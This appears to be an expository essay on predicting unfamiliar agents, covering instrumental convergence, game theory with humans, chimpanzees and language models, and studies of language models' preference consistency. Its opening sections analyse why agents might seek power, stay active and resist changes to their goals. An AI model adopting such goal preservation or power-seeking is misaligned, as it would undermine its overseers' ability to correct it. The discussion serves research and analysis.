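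An agent with random desires that faces a one-off choice between any two options with different expected consequences is equally likely to choose either. It is as likely to prefer its own destruction as its survival. When there are three options, the agent has at least a 25% chance of choosing each one, so it can't have more than a 50% chance of choosing any of them. In Gallow's example, the chances are 38%, 33% and 29%.

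These differences arise because the agent leans towards options that leave less to chance. An option with many possible outcomes has an expected utility that averages many random desires, so it is less often the best or worst available than an option with one certain outcome. This tendency doesn't particularly favour resources or survival. Gallow suggests that a highly disruptive machine might leave more to chance by surviving than by shutting down.

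The bias can be much stronger when a choice leads to further choices. Suppose an agent sees a different prize on each of five days, can take only one, and has to take the last if it has refused the others. If each prize is equally likely to be the one it wants most, it has an 80% chance of turning down the first. The 75% chance of staying active in the small tree has the same explanation.

An agent that leans towards having more choices later doesn't necessarily lean towards survival. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If it plays and survives, it gets the same choice again. If its desires are random, it will probably play the first round, because playing is the only way to reach most of the possible endings. Almost any real animal would take the safe option, because its desires aren't random.

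Gallow finds a tendency for agents to keep their goals. Suppose an agent can either keep its desires and later choose between A and B, or change them in a way that guarantees it will choose A. It could end up with A or B and its original desires, or with A and changed desires. If its desires for these three outcomes come from the same distribution, it has a two in three chance of preferring to keep its desires, since two of the three outcomes leave them unchanged.

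*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* denies that rational agents tend to preserve their goals, because giving up a goal is not in itself a failure to take the means to it. This may show that giving up a goal isn't irrational. But a forecaster wants to know what the agent will do while it still has the goal, when it can foresee that giving up the goal will leave it unfinished.

Tarsney accepts that an agent might dislike the act of seeking power, but argues that if we know nothing about the agent, it is just as likely to enjoy it, so such feelings shouldn't affect the overall tendency to seek power. This is compatible with Gallow's even odds. If there is some chance that the agent cares only about where it ends up, the extra options in the more powerful position make the agent slightly more likely to choose it.

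Tarsney and Gallow differ more about what to conclude from a modest tendency. Tarsney says that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. Gallow warns that an action can be more likely than its alternatives without being likely. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either. Both points are fair, since a modest probability can be reason enough to take precautions without being enough to predict what the agent will do.

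### Extraterrestrial motives

Lane (2025), in *The extraterrestrial hypothesis*, applies instrumental convergence to aliens. He argues that scholars should take seriously the possibility that an extraterrestrial civilization is active on Earth. One common objection is that nobody would cross interstellar space just to hide from us. Lane replies by working out what an advanced civilization would want:

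1. We can know nothing about its ultimate goals, but any rational agent needs survival and resources.
2. To survive, it would look for threats and remove them. The resource it would most want from other planets is information, because it could make physical goods more cheaply at home.
3. It would therefore send out self-replicating probes to study inhabited planets in secret.
4. It would leave a civilization alone as long as it was still learning from it, and act against it once the danger outweighed the value of the information.

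Lane contrasts this with the "dark forest" hypothesis from Liu Cixin's science fiction, in which every civilization destroys any other it finds because it can't be sure of the other's intentions. Lane points out that a civilization interested only in survival could have sent probes to destroy possible rivals long before they developed technology. Many planets are billions of years older than Earth, and we are still here. Our survival counts against a nearby civilization having followed such a policy for a long time, but it isn't evidence that one is studying us, because we would also still be here if nobody were studying us.

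Each step in Lane's argument requires stronger assumptions than the one before. He defines a rational agent as one whose behaviour is at least partly shaped by flexible, general-purpose thinking. This requirement is much weaker than maximizing expected utility, and an agent could meet it while neglecting its own survival. Lane also assumes that a civilization acts as a single agent towards outsiders. He does so because there would otherwise be too much room for speculation, which is a reason to want the assumption to be true but isn't evidence for it.

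The fourth step depends entirely on how the aliens weigh their goals. Suppose they value what they learn from Earth at 1 unit a year, and think we have a one in 1,000 chance each year of destroying them. If they value their survival at 500 units, their expected loss from watching us is half a unit a year, so they keep watching. If they value it at 2,000 units, the expected loss is 2 units a year, and they have reason to attack. Two civilizations with the same instrumental goals could therefore treat us in opposite ways. A third might do neither because, as Lane notes, an attack could reveal its position to somebody more advanced.

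Lane knows the danger of filling such gaps with human attitudes. He criticizes the people who first searched for alien radio signals for assuming that aliens would also want to make contact, a mistake that intelligence analysts call the mirror image fallacy. But he supports his own account with examples of what frightened or competitive humans do: the history of spying, the extermination of peaceful peoples and an American vice president's remark about a 1% chance of nuclear terrorism.

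His hypothesis would also be hard to test, because both a sighting and the absence of one would fit it. It predicts that alien probes will usually hide but may attract attention when they want to test our defences.

Exopsychology, a small field that studies how extraterrestrials might think and how people imagine them, uses the human example more cautiously. In *Inferring their minds and analysing our beliefs*, Döbler and Carbon accept that we have to start from life on Earth because it is the only life we know, but they call it inadmissible anthropocentrism to treat something as universal only because humans do it. In 1975, Michael Hart argued that extraterrestrials don't exist. He reasoned that because humans have colonized new territory, at least one other species would probably have colonized the galaxy, and none has. Döbler and Carbon object that he treats a possible course of history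 as a probable one.

Döbler and Carbon prefer to ask what must be true of any beings whose technology we could detect. Such beings would have had to cope with the demands of their environment for a long time, learn to manipulate materials, and probably cooperate and pass on knowledge. They don't claim that alien minds would match ours in detail. They also quote the psychologist Albert Harrison, who warned that refusing to speculate is also risky because it could make us overlook useful ideas.

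By this standard, part of Lane's argument is reasonable, since a species that never protected itself wouldn't have lasted long enough to build probes. But like the earlier arguments from evolution, this doesn't show how much risk the species would now accept to remove a distant threat, or whether its machines would share its concern for survival.

### A tendency or a particular action

A 75% chance of staying active describes our uncertainty about a probe's goals, not how often a given probe would stay active. In the small tree, three quarters of the possible probes would always stay active and the rest would always shut down. Sending ten identical probes wouldn't average out the odd ones, because all ten would do the same thing.

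Predictions about a particular probe are safer when the same action would serve nearly every goal it might have. If a probe could refuel without risk, delay or any other drawback, almost any unfinished project would give it a reason to do so, and few goals would give it a reason to refuse. Each drawback we add makes refusing the better choice under more of the possible goals. Whether the probe would attack a spacecraft to get the fuel depends on how it values the fuel, the danger and the spacecraft.

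Instrumental convergence gives the analyst some reason to think the probe would rather not be destroyed. But she also has to decide which agent she is predicting. If the probe serves a civilization, the reason to survive applies to the civilization, which may give up little by losing one probe to find out how well humans can fight.

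## Predicting an unfamiliar opponent in a game

Whether the probe should approach a human spacecraft depends on what the crew will do, and that depends on what the crew expects the probe to do. Game theorists call any situation like this a game. Choices in a game are harder to predict than an animal's choice between two foods, because each side has to predict both what the other will do and what the other expects it to do.

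Suppose the probe and the spacecraft are flying straight at each other, and each has to swerve to its own left or its own right. They miss if both swerve left or both swerve right. Even if the analyst knows that both sides are perfectly rational and want to avoid a collision, she can't tell which way the probe will go. It should swerve right if it expects the crew to swerve right, and left if it expects them to swerve left.

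A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. Both swerving right is an equilibrium, and so is both swerving left. Pilots on Earth have a rule that both turn right, but the probe may not know it.

Predictions in other games often rest on a stronger assumption, common knowledge of rationality. This means that all the players are rational, they all know this, they all know that they all know it, and so on without end.

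### A short centipede game

In a centipede game, two players take turns to either take the larger share of a growing pot, which ends the game, or pass. The economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey used these amounts in a 1992 experiment:

| How the game ends | Ann gets | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann takes at move 1 | $0.40 | $0.10 |
| Ben takes at move 2 | $0.20 | $0.80 |
| Ann takes at move 3 | $1.60 | $0.40 |
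| Ben takes at move 4 | $0.80 | $3.20 |
| Nobody takes | $6.40 | $1.60 |

If both players care only about their own money, we can solve the game by backward induction, which means starting from the last move:

1. At move 4, Ben prefers $3.20 to $1.60, so he would take.
2. At move 3, Ann expects this. She prefers $1.60 to $0.80, so she would take.
3. At move 2, Ben expects that. He prefers $0.80 to $0.40, so he would take.
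4. At move 1, Ann prefers $0.40 to $0.20, so she takes and the game is over.

Ann's first move depends on her knowing that Ben is rational, and also that he knows that she knows he is. Robert Aumann proved in 1995 that common knowledge of rationality leads to this outcome in games like this one. Ken Binmore and other game theorists objected that the assumption doesn't tell Ben what to think if Ann passes anyway. He has just seen her do something he was sure she wouldn't do, so he needs some other way to predict her next move.

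A small doubt about Ben can change Ann's best move. Suppose she thinks there is a 5% chance that he always passes, and otherwise expects him to take at move 2. If they both pass, she can conclude that he always passes, so she passes again and collects $6.40. Passing at move 1 is worth 0.05 × $6.40 + 0.95 × $0.20 = $0.51 on average, which is more than the $0.40 she could take. Passing is the better move whenever she thinks the chance that he always passes is above about 3%.

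If Ann's doubt is larger, a rational Ben can take advantage of it. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that he always passes, and he knows this. He should pass at move 2 to maintain her doubt. At move 3, passing is worth 0.2 × $6.40 + 0.8 × $0.80 = $1.92 to her, against $1.60 for taking, so she passes again and he takes $3.20 at move 4. Both players act rationally, but they pass three times in a game where backward induction predicts no passes. An analyst facing an alien probe would have far more doubt about her opponent than Ann has about Ben.

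### How people play

People rarely follow backward induction, which predicts that the first player in a centipede game will end it on the first move. In McKelvey and Palfrey's four-move games, the first player did so only 7% of the time. About 73% of games ended at move 2 or 3, and in 5% the players passed at every move.

People's choices in the centipede game seem to depend partly on who they are playing. In a 2009 study by Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij, students ended the game at the first move about 3% of the time against other students, but about 30% of the time against chess players. Chess players usually ended it at the first move when they played each other. But they rarely did so in a later experiment by Steven Levitt, John List and Sally Sadoff, which makes it doubtful that skill at chess carries over to this game.

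In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money, and if the responder refuses, neither gets anything. If both care only about money, the responder should accept any positive amount, so the proposer should offer the smallest amount possible. But *Action Being Character* reports that the usual result is close to an even split, and Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, says that people often refuse offers below about 30% of the sum.

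Refusing money violates none of the preference axioms. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999 that people dislike unequal outcomes. Suppose a responder loses 0.75 units of utility for every dollar the proposer gets beyond what she gets. If they are dividing $10, an offer of $2 leaves her $6 behind and is worth 2 − 4.5 = −2.5 to her, so she prefers to refuse and get nothing. An offer of $4 is worth 4 − 1.5 = 2.5, so she accepts. A prediction that she would accept $2 fails because it wrongly assumes that her only goal is money.

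A proposer who expects low offers to be refused may make a generous offer for selfish reasons. If responders accept 20% of $1 offers and 95% of $4 offers, a proposer dividing $10 earns an average of $1.80 by offering $1 and $5.70 by offering $4. To infer what the proposer wants from the offer, an observer would need to know what the proposer expected the responder to do.

### Level-k reasoning

Level-k models assume that people think about their opponents for only a few steps. Level-0 players don't think about their opponents. A level-1 player chooses the best response to level-0 players, a level-2 player the best response to level-1 players, and so on.

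The standard test asks everyone in a group to choose a number from 0 to 100. The winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. If the group is large, a player's own number hardly affects the average, and the levels work out like this:

| Level | Average expected from the others | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no expectation | random, 50 on average |
| 1 | 50 | 33 |
| 2 | 33 | 22 |
| 3 | 22 | 15 |

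Each further step lowers the number by a third, and the only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0. In Rosemarie Nagel's experiments, published in 1995, people's first choices averaged about 37, which made the target about 24. A level-2 player would have come very close, and someone who chose 0 would have lost. To win, a player has to think one step further than the others, so a player can lose by thinking too far ahead.

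Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, used this game to test what people expect from an unfamiliar kind of opponent. They had 72 students play in groups of three, first against other students and then against two language models, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2. The students chose 29 on average against people and 23 against the models, and the share who chose 0 rose from 4% to 15%. Of the 11 who chose 0 against the models, six said they expected the models to reason their way to 0, and four expected them to cooperate.

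Both models had chosen 50. The students who chose 0 still won, because 0, 50 and 50 average 33, which makes the target 22, and 22 is closer to 0 than to 50. They couldn't have learned from the result alone that they had badly misjudged their opponents. Some of the drop from 29 to 23 may also have come from practice, since everyone played against people first. The difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant when Barak and Costa-Gomes left out the session in which the matching game against people came at the very start.

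### Chimpanzees

A nonhuman mind's choices can fit game theory's predictions better than a human's. In *Chimpanzee choice rates in competitive games match equilibrium game theory predictions* (Martin, Bhui and colleagues, 2014), paired chimpanzees each pressed the left or right side of a touchscreen. The matcher got food if both pressed the same side, and the mismatcher got food if they pressed different sides.

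An opponent can exploit a predictable player, so in equilibrium both players mix their choices. Suppose the matcher gets three pieces of food for a match on the left and one for a match on the right. If the mismatcher chose each side half the time, the matcher would do best by always pressing left, and the mismatcher could then win every time by pressing right. The matcher does equally well on both sides only when the mismatcher presses right 75% of the time. Pressing left then earns the matcher an average of 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 pieces, and pressing right earns 0.75 × 1 = 0.75. Oddly, changing the matcher's rewards should change the mismatcher's behaviour but not the matcher's.

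The chimpanzees played very close to equilibrium. In three games where the mismatchers should have pressed right 50%, 75% and 80% of the time, they did so 50%, 73% and 79% of the time. The matchers stayed close to 50%, as they should. In the one game that people also played, the chimpanzees' choices differed from equilibrium by an average of 2 percentage points and people's by 13.5.

The two species played under different conditions. The chimpanzees were mothers paired with their own offspring and had more practice, while the people were paired with strangers. But the chimpanzees were still closer to equilibrium when Martin and colleagues compared only the first 400 rounds, and people in many other experiments have missed equilibrium by about as much as the people in this one.

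The chimpanzees probably did well because they adjusted more strongly to what their opponents had recently done, although the analysis behind this explanation excluded the quarter of their sessions in which they heavily favoured one side. An animal can approach equilibrium in this way without working out what its opponent is thinking. The result therefore gives some reason to expect equilibrium play from an opponent that has played the same game hundreds of times, but much less reason to expect it in a first meeting with a probe.

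Chimpanzees also seem closer than people to the textbook prediction in the ultimatum game, although researchers dispute this. Keith Jensen, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello (2007) let chimpanzees choose between two fixed ways of dividing ten raisins. Responders accepted almost any offer above zero, including two raisins when the proposer could have offered five. Darby Proctor and colleagues (2013) used tokens that stood for different divisions of food and found that proposers chose equal splits more often when they needed the responder's cooperation. Critics replied that no responder in that study refused an offer, so the proposers had no reason to fear refusal and may not have understood the game.

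More recent experiments suggest that self-interest can lead apes to make fairer offers. In *Chimpanzees and bonobos use social leverage in an ultimatum game* (Sánchez-Amaro and Rossano, 2021), proposers offered more when responders had another way to get food, and responders took that alternative instead of accepting unequal offers. In *Chimpanzees engage in competitive altruism in a triadic ultimatum game* (Sánchez-Amaro, Maurits and Haun, 2024), chimpanzees raised their offers over time when two proposers competed for one responder. Neither result requires a human-like dislike of unfairness, because an ape that can get three grapes elsewhere has a good reason to refuse one.

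### Language models

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) tested models now several generations old, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, in ten-round games. One game was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player got 8 points a round if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the other player got 0.

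GPT-4 began by cooperating, but after its partner defected once, it never cooperated again, even when the partner cooperated in every later round. This is harsh, but defecting against a partner who always cooperates earns 10 points a round instead of 8. If the last round is known, backward induction also implies defecting in every round. GPT-4 became more forgiving when told that the other player might make mistakes.

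GPT-4 did worse in a coordination game called the Battle of the Sexes. The players score only if they choose the same option, but each prefers a different one. A match gives 10 points to the player who prefers that option and 7 to the other. People often solve this by taking turns. When GPT-4 played a partner that alternated, it kept choosing its own favourite, so they matched only half the time. Over ten rounds, GPT-4 would score 50 points this way, compared with 85 if it had taken turns too.

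When Akata and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict its partner's next move, it nevertheless predicted the alternation correctly from round 5, but it did not use these predictions when choosing its own moves. It started to alternate only when the prompt made it predict the partner's move before choosing its own. This change also improved its coordination with people in an experiment with 195 participants. An analyst who knew that GPT-4 could predict the pattern would have been wrong to assume that it would act on its predictions.

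Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, found a related gap in newer models. They designed games in which each level of reasoning leads to a different move. In many standard games, different levels can lead to the same move. Suppose two players are dividing ten items and get nothing if their claims total more than ten. If a level-0 player claims six, a level-1 player should claim four, and a level-2 player should claim six again. An observer who sees a claim of six can't tell whether the player has thought two steps ahead or not at all.

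Zhang and Sarkar tested four models in four games against opponents from level 0 to level 9. In one game, each player asks for between 50 and 70 points and gets that many, plus 24 more for asking for exactly two fewer than the opponent. A level-0 player asks for 70, a level-1 player for 68, a level-2 player for 66, and so on. When the prompt described the opponent's level, three of the models chose exactly the right move in 71% to 93% of trials, depending on the game. The fourth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, often stopped one level short of the right move.

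The models had more trouble when they had to infer the opponent's level from 30 of its past moves, which the researchers generated with a version of the noisy-rationality formula. When the past moves were fairly reliable, the models were right in 80% to 91% of trials in the game above, but in fewer than 20% in an auction and fewer than 3% in a bargaining game. Against opponents that weren't reasoning strategically at all, the models often reasoned several steps too far, like the students who expected ChatGPT to choose 0.

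Familiar games may also make models look more capable than they are. In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, payoff tables with no names or stories. It did well on famous games but came close to equilibrium in only 34% of unnamed games with two options per player, and in 2% of those with five. Training it on smaller games raised the five-option figure to 61%. These figures count the best of four attempts. The tests may underestimate what such models can work out, because they required a strict answer format that a larger model mostly failed to follow.

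Researchers also disagree about how models play the two-thirds game. *Strategizing with AI* (2025) repeated 16 classic experiments with models including Claude Sonnet 4, according to HSE, a Russian university. It reports that most models choose lower numbers than people do, which suggests more steps of reasoning. But Lu (2025), in *Game-theory behaviour of large language models*, found that models reasoned at levels 0 to 1, below people in earlier studies.

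The models in *Strategizing with AI* also missed an easy answer in the two-player version. The lower number always wins in that version, because the target, two thirds of the average, is always closer to it. For example, 30 and 60 average 45, which makes the target 30. A player who chooses 0 therefore can't lose. People often miss this too, and only 16 of Barak and Costa-Gomes's 72 students chose 0 in at least one of their two-player games.

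Teo argues that models reproduce the textbook solutions to well-known games and don't depart from them as people do. The published comparisons he surveys don't fit this claim very well. In one, GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65% of single-round prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 37% for people, although the textbook answer is to defect. The result could reflect a preference for cooperation itself or an expectation that the partner would cooperate, so it is weak evidence about the model's preferences.

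### When a threat fails

Deterrence means preventing an action by threatening to respond to it, and it depends heavily on predicting the opponent correctly. Suppose humans threaten to destroy the probe if it takes a satellite that it values at 10 units. The threat works if the extra risk of destruction, multiplied by the value the probe places on its survival, is more than 10.

| The probe | Value of its survival | Chance of attack if it takes the satellite | Chance of attack if it doesn't | Expected loss from taking it | Deterred? |
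|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to survive and believes the threat | 100 | 50% | 0% | 50 | yes |
| Is expendable | 5 | 50% | 0% | 2.5 | no |
| Doubts the threat | 100 | 5% | 0% | 5 | no |
| Expects an attack anyway | 100 | 50% | 45% | 5 | no |

All four probes could be perfectly consistent. If the analyst wrongly assumes the probe fears destruction as a person would, she may leave the satellite unguarded. If the probe expects an attack whatever it does, a stronger threat could convince it to strike first.

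The probe also has reason to doubt a threat that would leave the humans worse off if they carried it out. Once the probe has taken the satellite, attacking it won't undo the loss and may start a war. By backward induction, humans who cared only about the consequences would then do nothing, and a probe that expected this would ignore the threat. A purely selfish responder in the ultimatum game can't credibly threaten to refuse $1 for the same reason. People's threats to refuse are believable because many of them would give up money to punish an unfair offer, but the probe would have to know this about people.

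### The dispute in international relations

Political scientists have long argued about whether to assume that states are rational. Davis (2022), in *Better than a bet*, traces one defence of this assumption to Kenneth Waltz, who adapted Friedman's argument about firms. No world government protects states from each other, so states that don't act as if they were looking after their security tend to "fall by the wayside".

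James Fearon used the rational-choice assumption to ask why wars happen. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each of them 10. War is then worth 50 − 10 = 40 to each side, so both would do better with any division that gives each of them more than 40. If they fight anyway, something must have kept them from agreeing, such as private information about their strength. Even when the model wrongly predicts peace, it helps researchers identify possible reasons the states failed to agree.

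Behavioural researchers reply that leaders often misread the situation before they weigh their options. Davis reports that Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein found that in real crises both sides often saw themselves as defending the status quo. A leader who thinks he is defending himself may see a threat meant to deter him as aggression. Davis also asks whether any concession could have prevented war with Hitler in 1938. If Hitler wanted war for its own sake, fighting wasn't simply a loss to him, and the range of acceptable deals in Fearon's argument may not have existed.

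Davis thinks rational-choice assumptions suit dangerous, competitive settings where mistakes are quickly fatal and decision-makers have good information and agree about what causes what. One example is Europe between about 1450 and 1550, when better cannon made castles vulnerable and many small states disappeared. Where states are safer or the facts are unclear, he gives more weight to leaders' psychology.

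This seems a sensible compromise for human states, but the analyst doesn't know which of these conditions produced the probe.

She may do better with a move that doesn't depend on predicting the probe, like choosing 0 in the two-player guessing game. For example, keeping a spare satellite ready would limit the damage from all four probes in the table. It would also be less likely than a threat to look like preparation for an attack.

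## Whether language models have consistent preferences

Researchers can ask a language model to choose between hundreds of pairs of outcomes, which they can't do with the alien probe. They can also put each question in a fresh session, so that earlier answers don't influence later ones. Preferences measured by asking an agent to choose between described outcomes are called elicited preferences. Recent studies disagree about how consistent language models' elicited preferences are, largely because they test consistency in different ways.

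### Fitting a utility function to a model

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked whether a single utility function could describe a language model's choices. They wrote 500 short outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and tested 23 models in these steps:

1. Show the model two outcomes and ask which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer.
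2. Ask repeatedly, with the outcomes in both orders, and record how often the model picks each one.
3. Do the same for many other pairs, concentrating on those likely to be most informative.
4. Find the utilities that best explain the recorded choices.
5. Use those utilities to predict the model's choices between pairs held back from the fitting.

The fourth step assumes that the utility of each outcome varies randomly around an average. If outcome x has average utility μ(x) and spread σ(x), the chance that the model picks x over y is

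P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a random draw from a standard bell curve falls below z. Suppose two outcomes have average utilities that differ by 1. If each has a spread of 1, the model should pick the better one 76% of the time, and if each has a spread of 0.5, it should do so 92% of the time. This works much like the noisy-rationality formula, except that some outcomes can be noisier than others.

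No utilities can fit circular preferences well, so accurate predictions for new pairs show that the model's choices mostly follow one ranking.

### More capable models, more consistent choices

Mazeika and colleagues found that the fitted utilities predicted choices better for models that scored higher on a standard test of general knowledge. More capable models also had stronger preferences between outcomes and fewer circular preferences. In the largest models, preferences were circular in fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes, compared with 25% for an agent that chose at random.

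A consistent ranking of outcomes shows only completeness and transitivity, so the researchers tested separately whether models followed expected utility. They compared a model's utility for a lottery, such as a 50% chance of $100, with the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability. The two were closer in more capable models, including when the model had to supply the probabilities itself. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was close to the weighted average for the individual candidates.

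From these results, Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense". They also trained simple classifiers to read the utilities from a model's internal activity, and these worked better in larger models. This is some evidence that the model contains a real ranking, though a network can contain information without that information affecting its choices.

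The evidence for completeness is weaker. The researchers measured it by how decisively a model chose, but when a model has to answer "A" or "B", its answers can't show that it has no ranking. Thornley's test for a preferential gap, which slightly improves one of the two options, would be more informative. Capability may also matter simply because a model that understands the outcomes better should give steadier answers about them.

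The study's best-known result is an exchange rate between human lives. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although the researchers note that a model may deny such a preference if someone asks it directly. They calculated the rate by fitting a curve to the utility of saving N people from each country:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

If a is 1 for both countries and b is 2.3 higher for Japan, one Japanese life has the same utility as about ten American lives, because ln(10) is about 2.3. If a is 0.5 for both, the same difference in b gives a rate of about 100 to 1. A model whose preferences hardly depend on the number of lives can therefore produce an extreme exchange rate from a small difference between countries, so these rates are less reliable than the overall ranking.

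### Transitivity in investments and moral judgments

A narrower test also found few circular preferences. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and standard deviation (how widely the return varies). The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first.

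Buchanan and Foster point out that a language model picks its next word by a rule with the same form as the noisy-rationality formula. The model scores every possible word, and the scores take the place of utilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and β is 1 divided by the temperature. Following this rule doesn't make the model rational, because the scores could change arbitrarily from one question to the next. Researchers need to test whether the model's answers to separate questions fit one ranking.

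The models' preferences were mostly consistent. When a model picked A over B and B over C, it also picked A over C in 95.7% to 100% of cases for 11 of the models, and in 85.7% for Claude 4.5 Haiku. Random choices would score 50%. Every model also favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk over one with a lower return and higher risk.

The results for moral judgments were less clear-cut. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) showed five models pairs of wrongs and asked which was worse. Each wrong violated one of seven moral principles, such as loyalty, fairness or care for others' physical wellbeing. One pair might be a boy setting traps for stray cats and an American ambassador joking abroad about how stupid Americans are. They used six groups of examples and presented every pair in both orders, which gave 60 sets of 21 choices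 across the five models.

A single ranking fitted 36 of the 60 sets, including 10 of the 12 from GPT-5.2, the best result of any model. Only 8 sets passed a stricter test, in which the model had to favour the higher-ranked wrong with at least 90% probability in every pair. Wasson and colleagues also allowed for a model that switches among several rankings, each consistent, but this explained only 13 sets.

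Thirty-six out of 60 is far from random, since only 0.24% of the possible patterns of preference among seven items contain no circles, by the calculation Manheim used for imaginary agents. The test is much harder to pass than Buchanan and Foster's, because one circle anywhere in a set counts as a failure. Seven items form 35 triples. If each triple had a 1.4% chance of containing a circle, independently of the others, about 61% of sets would pass. Triples that share a pair aren't independent, but the example shows that similar behaviour can produce both "60% of sets" and "98% of triples".

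### Averaging over the order of options

The order of the options explains more of the disagreement. When Buchanan and Foster offered models two identical portfolios, most picked the same letter nearly every time. Qwen 3 14B did so in more than 99.9% of cases. This habit is harmless when the portfolios are identical, but it can determine the choice when they are almost equally good.

Mazeika's team presented each pair of options in both orders and combined the results, as did Buchanan and Foster. Suppose a model picks X over Y 90% of the time when X comes first, but only 30% of the time when Y comes first. The average is 60%, so the model appears to have a mild preference for X, even though it strongly prefers X in the first order and prefers Y in the second.

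Wasson and colleagues did look at each order separately. In 26 of 30 comparisons, reversing the order changed the model's ranking or which circles appeared. In one group of examples, Grok ranked a woman deliberately running over a squirrel as the worst of seven wrongs. With the order reversed, that act ranked second from the bottom, and the worst wrong was a man cancelling a blind date as soon as he saw the woman.

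The researchers then averaged each model's 12 sets of choices. Four of the five models now had a consistent ranking, and the four rankings were nearly the same, with physical harm the worst and disloyalty the least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking didn't match the model's choices in any individual set.

Wasson and colleagues don't discuss Mazeika's study, but their result is a reason to be careful with it. Correct predictions for new pairs show only that the averages follow a pattern, which the model may not follow each time it chooses. However, Wasson and colleagues averaged over different examples as well as different orders, so we can't tell from their result how much consistency comes from averaging over order alone.

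Which method is better depends on the prediction. Averaging across option orders is better for predicting a model's choices over thousands of questions with randomly ordered options, but predicting a single answer requires knowing which option comes first.

### Irrelevant options and changes of wording

Adding an option that nobody should want can also change a model's preference between the others. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others, and measured how much the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other changed. Their score is 1 if the odds stay the same and approaches 0 as the change grows. Gemma 4 had the lowest score, 0.122, which corresponds to the odds changing by a factor of about 15. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest, 0.920, which corresponds to a change of about 17%.

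These scores make decisive models look worse than they are. If two portfolios are equally risky and one returns 5 percentage points more, Buchanan and Foster's estimates imply that Gemma 4 picks the better one at odds of about 1,650 to 1. If adding a third portfolio cut those odds by a factor of 15, Gemma 4 would still pick the better one about 99% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B picks it only about 55% of the time even without the third portfolio, so its odds have little room to change. In terms of return, the third portfolio shifts Gemma 4's valuation by roughly 2 percentage points and Llama's by roughly 4. The extra option therefore rarely reverses a clear preference, but it can easily decide a close choice.

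Hummingbirds and worms showed similar effects, but hunger can't explain the effect in language models, because each question went to the model in a separate session. The position of the options probably contributes, since the models most biased towards one letter tended to have the lowest scores.

Wording had a larger effect in a study of shopping. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, had 12 models choose between a standard and a premium version of 100 products. Some prompts presented the purchase as a pleasure, such as a treat after earning a small reward, and others as something practical, such as a routine replacement. The average model chose the premium version more than twice as often when the wording suggested pleasure.

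That isn't necessarily inconsistent. The model was choosing for a user who said "I need" the product, and a person buying a treat may want better jam. Sun and colleagues suggest that models may be inferring the user's preferences from the wording. This explanation works less well for another pair of prompts, in which the user paid with a gift card or from a bank account and kept any leftover money either way. The gift card still increased premium choices by 36%, although this was the smallest of the five effects they tested.

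The models also responded to examples unrelated to the product. In a neutral question, they chose the premium version 49% of the time when all eight earlier examples in the prompt described practical purchases, and 74% of the time when all eight described purchases for pleasure.

Greater capability didn't reliably reduce these effects. The two largest Qwen 3 models were less sensitive to wording than the two smaller ones, but Gemma 3 27B was about three times as sensitive as Gemma 3 4B. Reasoning before answering made two of the Qwen models more sensitive. This is compatible with the finding that reasoning improves compliance with the axioms, because a model can rank options consistently within each description of a situation and still change its ranking when the description changes. Mazeika's outcomes were varied, but the questions about them were worded almost identically, so that study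 could miss such inconsistencies.

### Rankings and amounts

Models look much less consistent when they have to give numbers. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Each model read a description of what a person wanted from a flight, an apartment or a hotel, and estimated how much that person would pay. These estimates were not about the models' own preferences.

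The researchers asked two kinds of question whose answers should be consistent. Suppose a model says that the person would pay at most $300 for hotel room A and $200 for room B. If A costs $250 and B costs $180, A is $50 below the person's limit and B is $20 below. When asked how much B's price would have to change to make the two offers equally good, the model should answer that it must fall by $30.

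Five of the six models failed a statistical test of consistency in every group of questions, and the sixth failed in four of nine groups. Depending on the model, 42% to 88% of direct comparisons disagreed with the values the model had given for the separate items by more than chance would explain. Even the best-fitting set of values left a typical error of 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, and 19% to 45% for hotels.

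However, the two kinds of question led to clearly opposite choices in only 2% to 13% of comparisons, depending on the model. Buchanan and Foster's models showed a similar pattern, with a fairly stable ranking but unstable strengths of preference. A forced choice shows only which option is preferred, so it can hide large disagreements about how strongly it is preferred.

Those amounts matter for decisions under risk, because a ranking alone doesn't show which gambles an agent would accept.

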